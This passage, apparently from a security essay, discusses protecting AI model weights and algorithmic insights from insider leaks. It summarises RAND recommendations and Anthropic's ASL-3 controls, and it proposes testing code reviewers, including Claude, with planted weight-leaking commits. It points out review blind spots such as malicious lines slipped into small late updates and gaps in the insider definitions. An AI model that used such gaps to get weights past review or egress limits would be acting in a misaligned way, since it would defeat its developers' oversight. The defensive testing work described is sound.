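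The ideas behind a model can be even smaller. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to RAND's work on weights, notes that such ideas can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. They are also valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved, about every eight months, the computing power that language models needed for a given level of performance.

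Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, or dividing up information so that fewer people and systems hold a complete idea. For code, this could mean giving developers access only to the repositories they need. Review has to stop code that leaks an idea before it runs, because the transfer will be too fast to interrupt.

### What Anthropic says it does

Anthropic described some of its controls in a May 2025 report on its ASL-3 security standard. An employee who needs access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. Anthropic had also set what it called "preliminary" limits on outgoing data. It expected these limits eventually to be low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, which suggests that they were not yet that low.

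For repositories containing weights or security infrastructure, Anthropic requires signed commits and extra reviews of some changes, and gives particular teams responsibility for critical code. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, and recheck small updates to pull requests that people have already approved. That saves time, but an insider might put a malicious line in a small late update, so it would be worth testing Claude on such updates with malicious code planted in them.

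According to Anthropic's announcement, the standard's more than 100 controls mainly target sophisticated non-state attackers. The standard covers "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights. It excludes anyone who has lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access. Many of the developers best placed to write a convincing leak are probably in the excluded group. The definition does not mention someone who can change the code on those systems but cannot log in to them.

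Anthropic says it follows all of these practices. It also reports simulated attacks, penetration tests and outside audits, and says that early audits led to important suggestions for improving its design. It does not publish the results or say how often its reviews catch a planted leak. It was still working to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways around them.

Anthropic's account covers one company in 2025, and that company's controls may have changed since. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, but according to the draft, they do not necessarily endorse it. The draft also does not describe either company's current controls.

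### A test of weight-leaking commits

None of these works measures how often any check detects a commit that leaks weights. General results for reviewer models are a poor substitute because those tests mostly used planted bugs, while a leak may be correct code that copies a file to the wrong place.

A company could test a review tool on a copy of its own training and serving code, using dummy weights and a destination it controls. Developers who know the code would write the leaking changes, with permission. Other developers would write honest changes that also move weights, such as adding a real backup site or supporting a new file format. Without the honest changes, a tool could score well by flagging every change that mentions a weight file.

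The company would send each change separately to the data-flow check, a reviewer model and a human reviewer, to see which leaks only one of them caught. A leak would count as caught only if the method identified both the data and where it was going. The reviewers should not know when the test is happening. If a method caught 59 out of 59 independent leaks, the company could be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of leaks of that kind.

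The company could then run the missed changes in an isolated copy of the system, with its limits on outgoing data switched on. RAND already recommends regularly trying to get data out of the protected system, using both software and people. If those attempts started from commits that had passed review, they would show how much of the dummy file got out before anyone stopped it.
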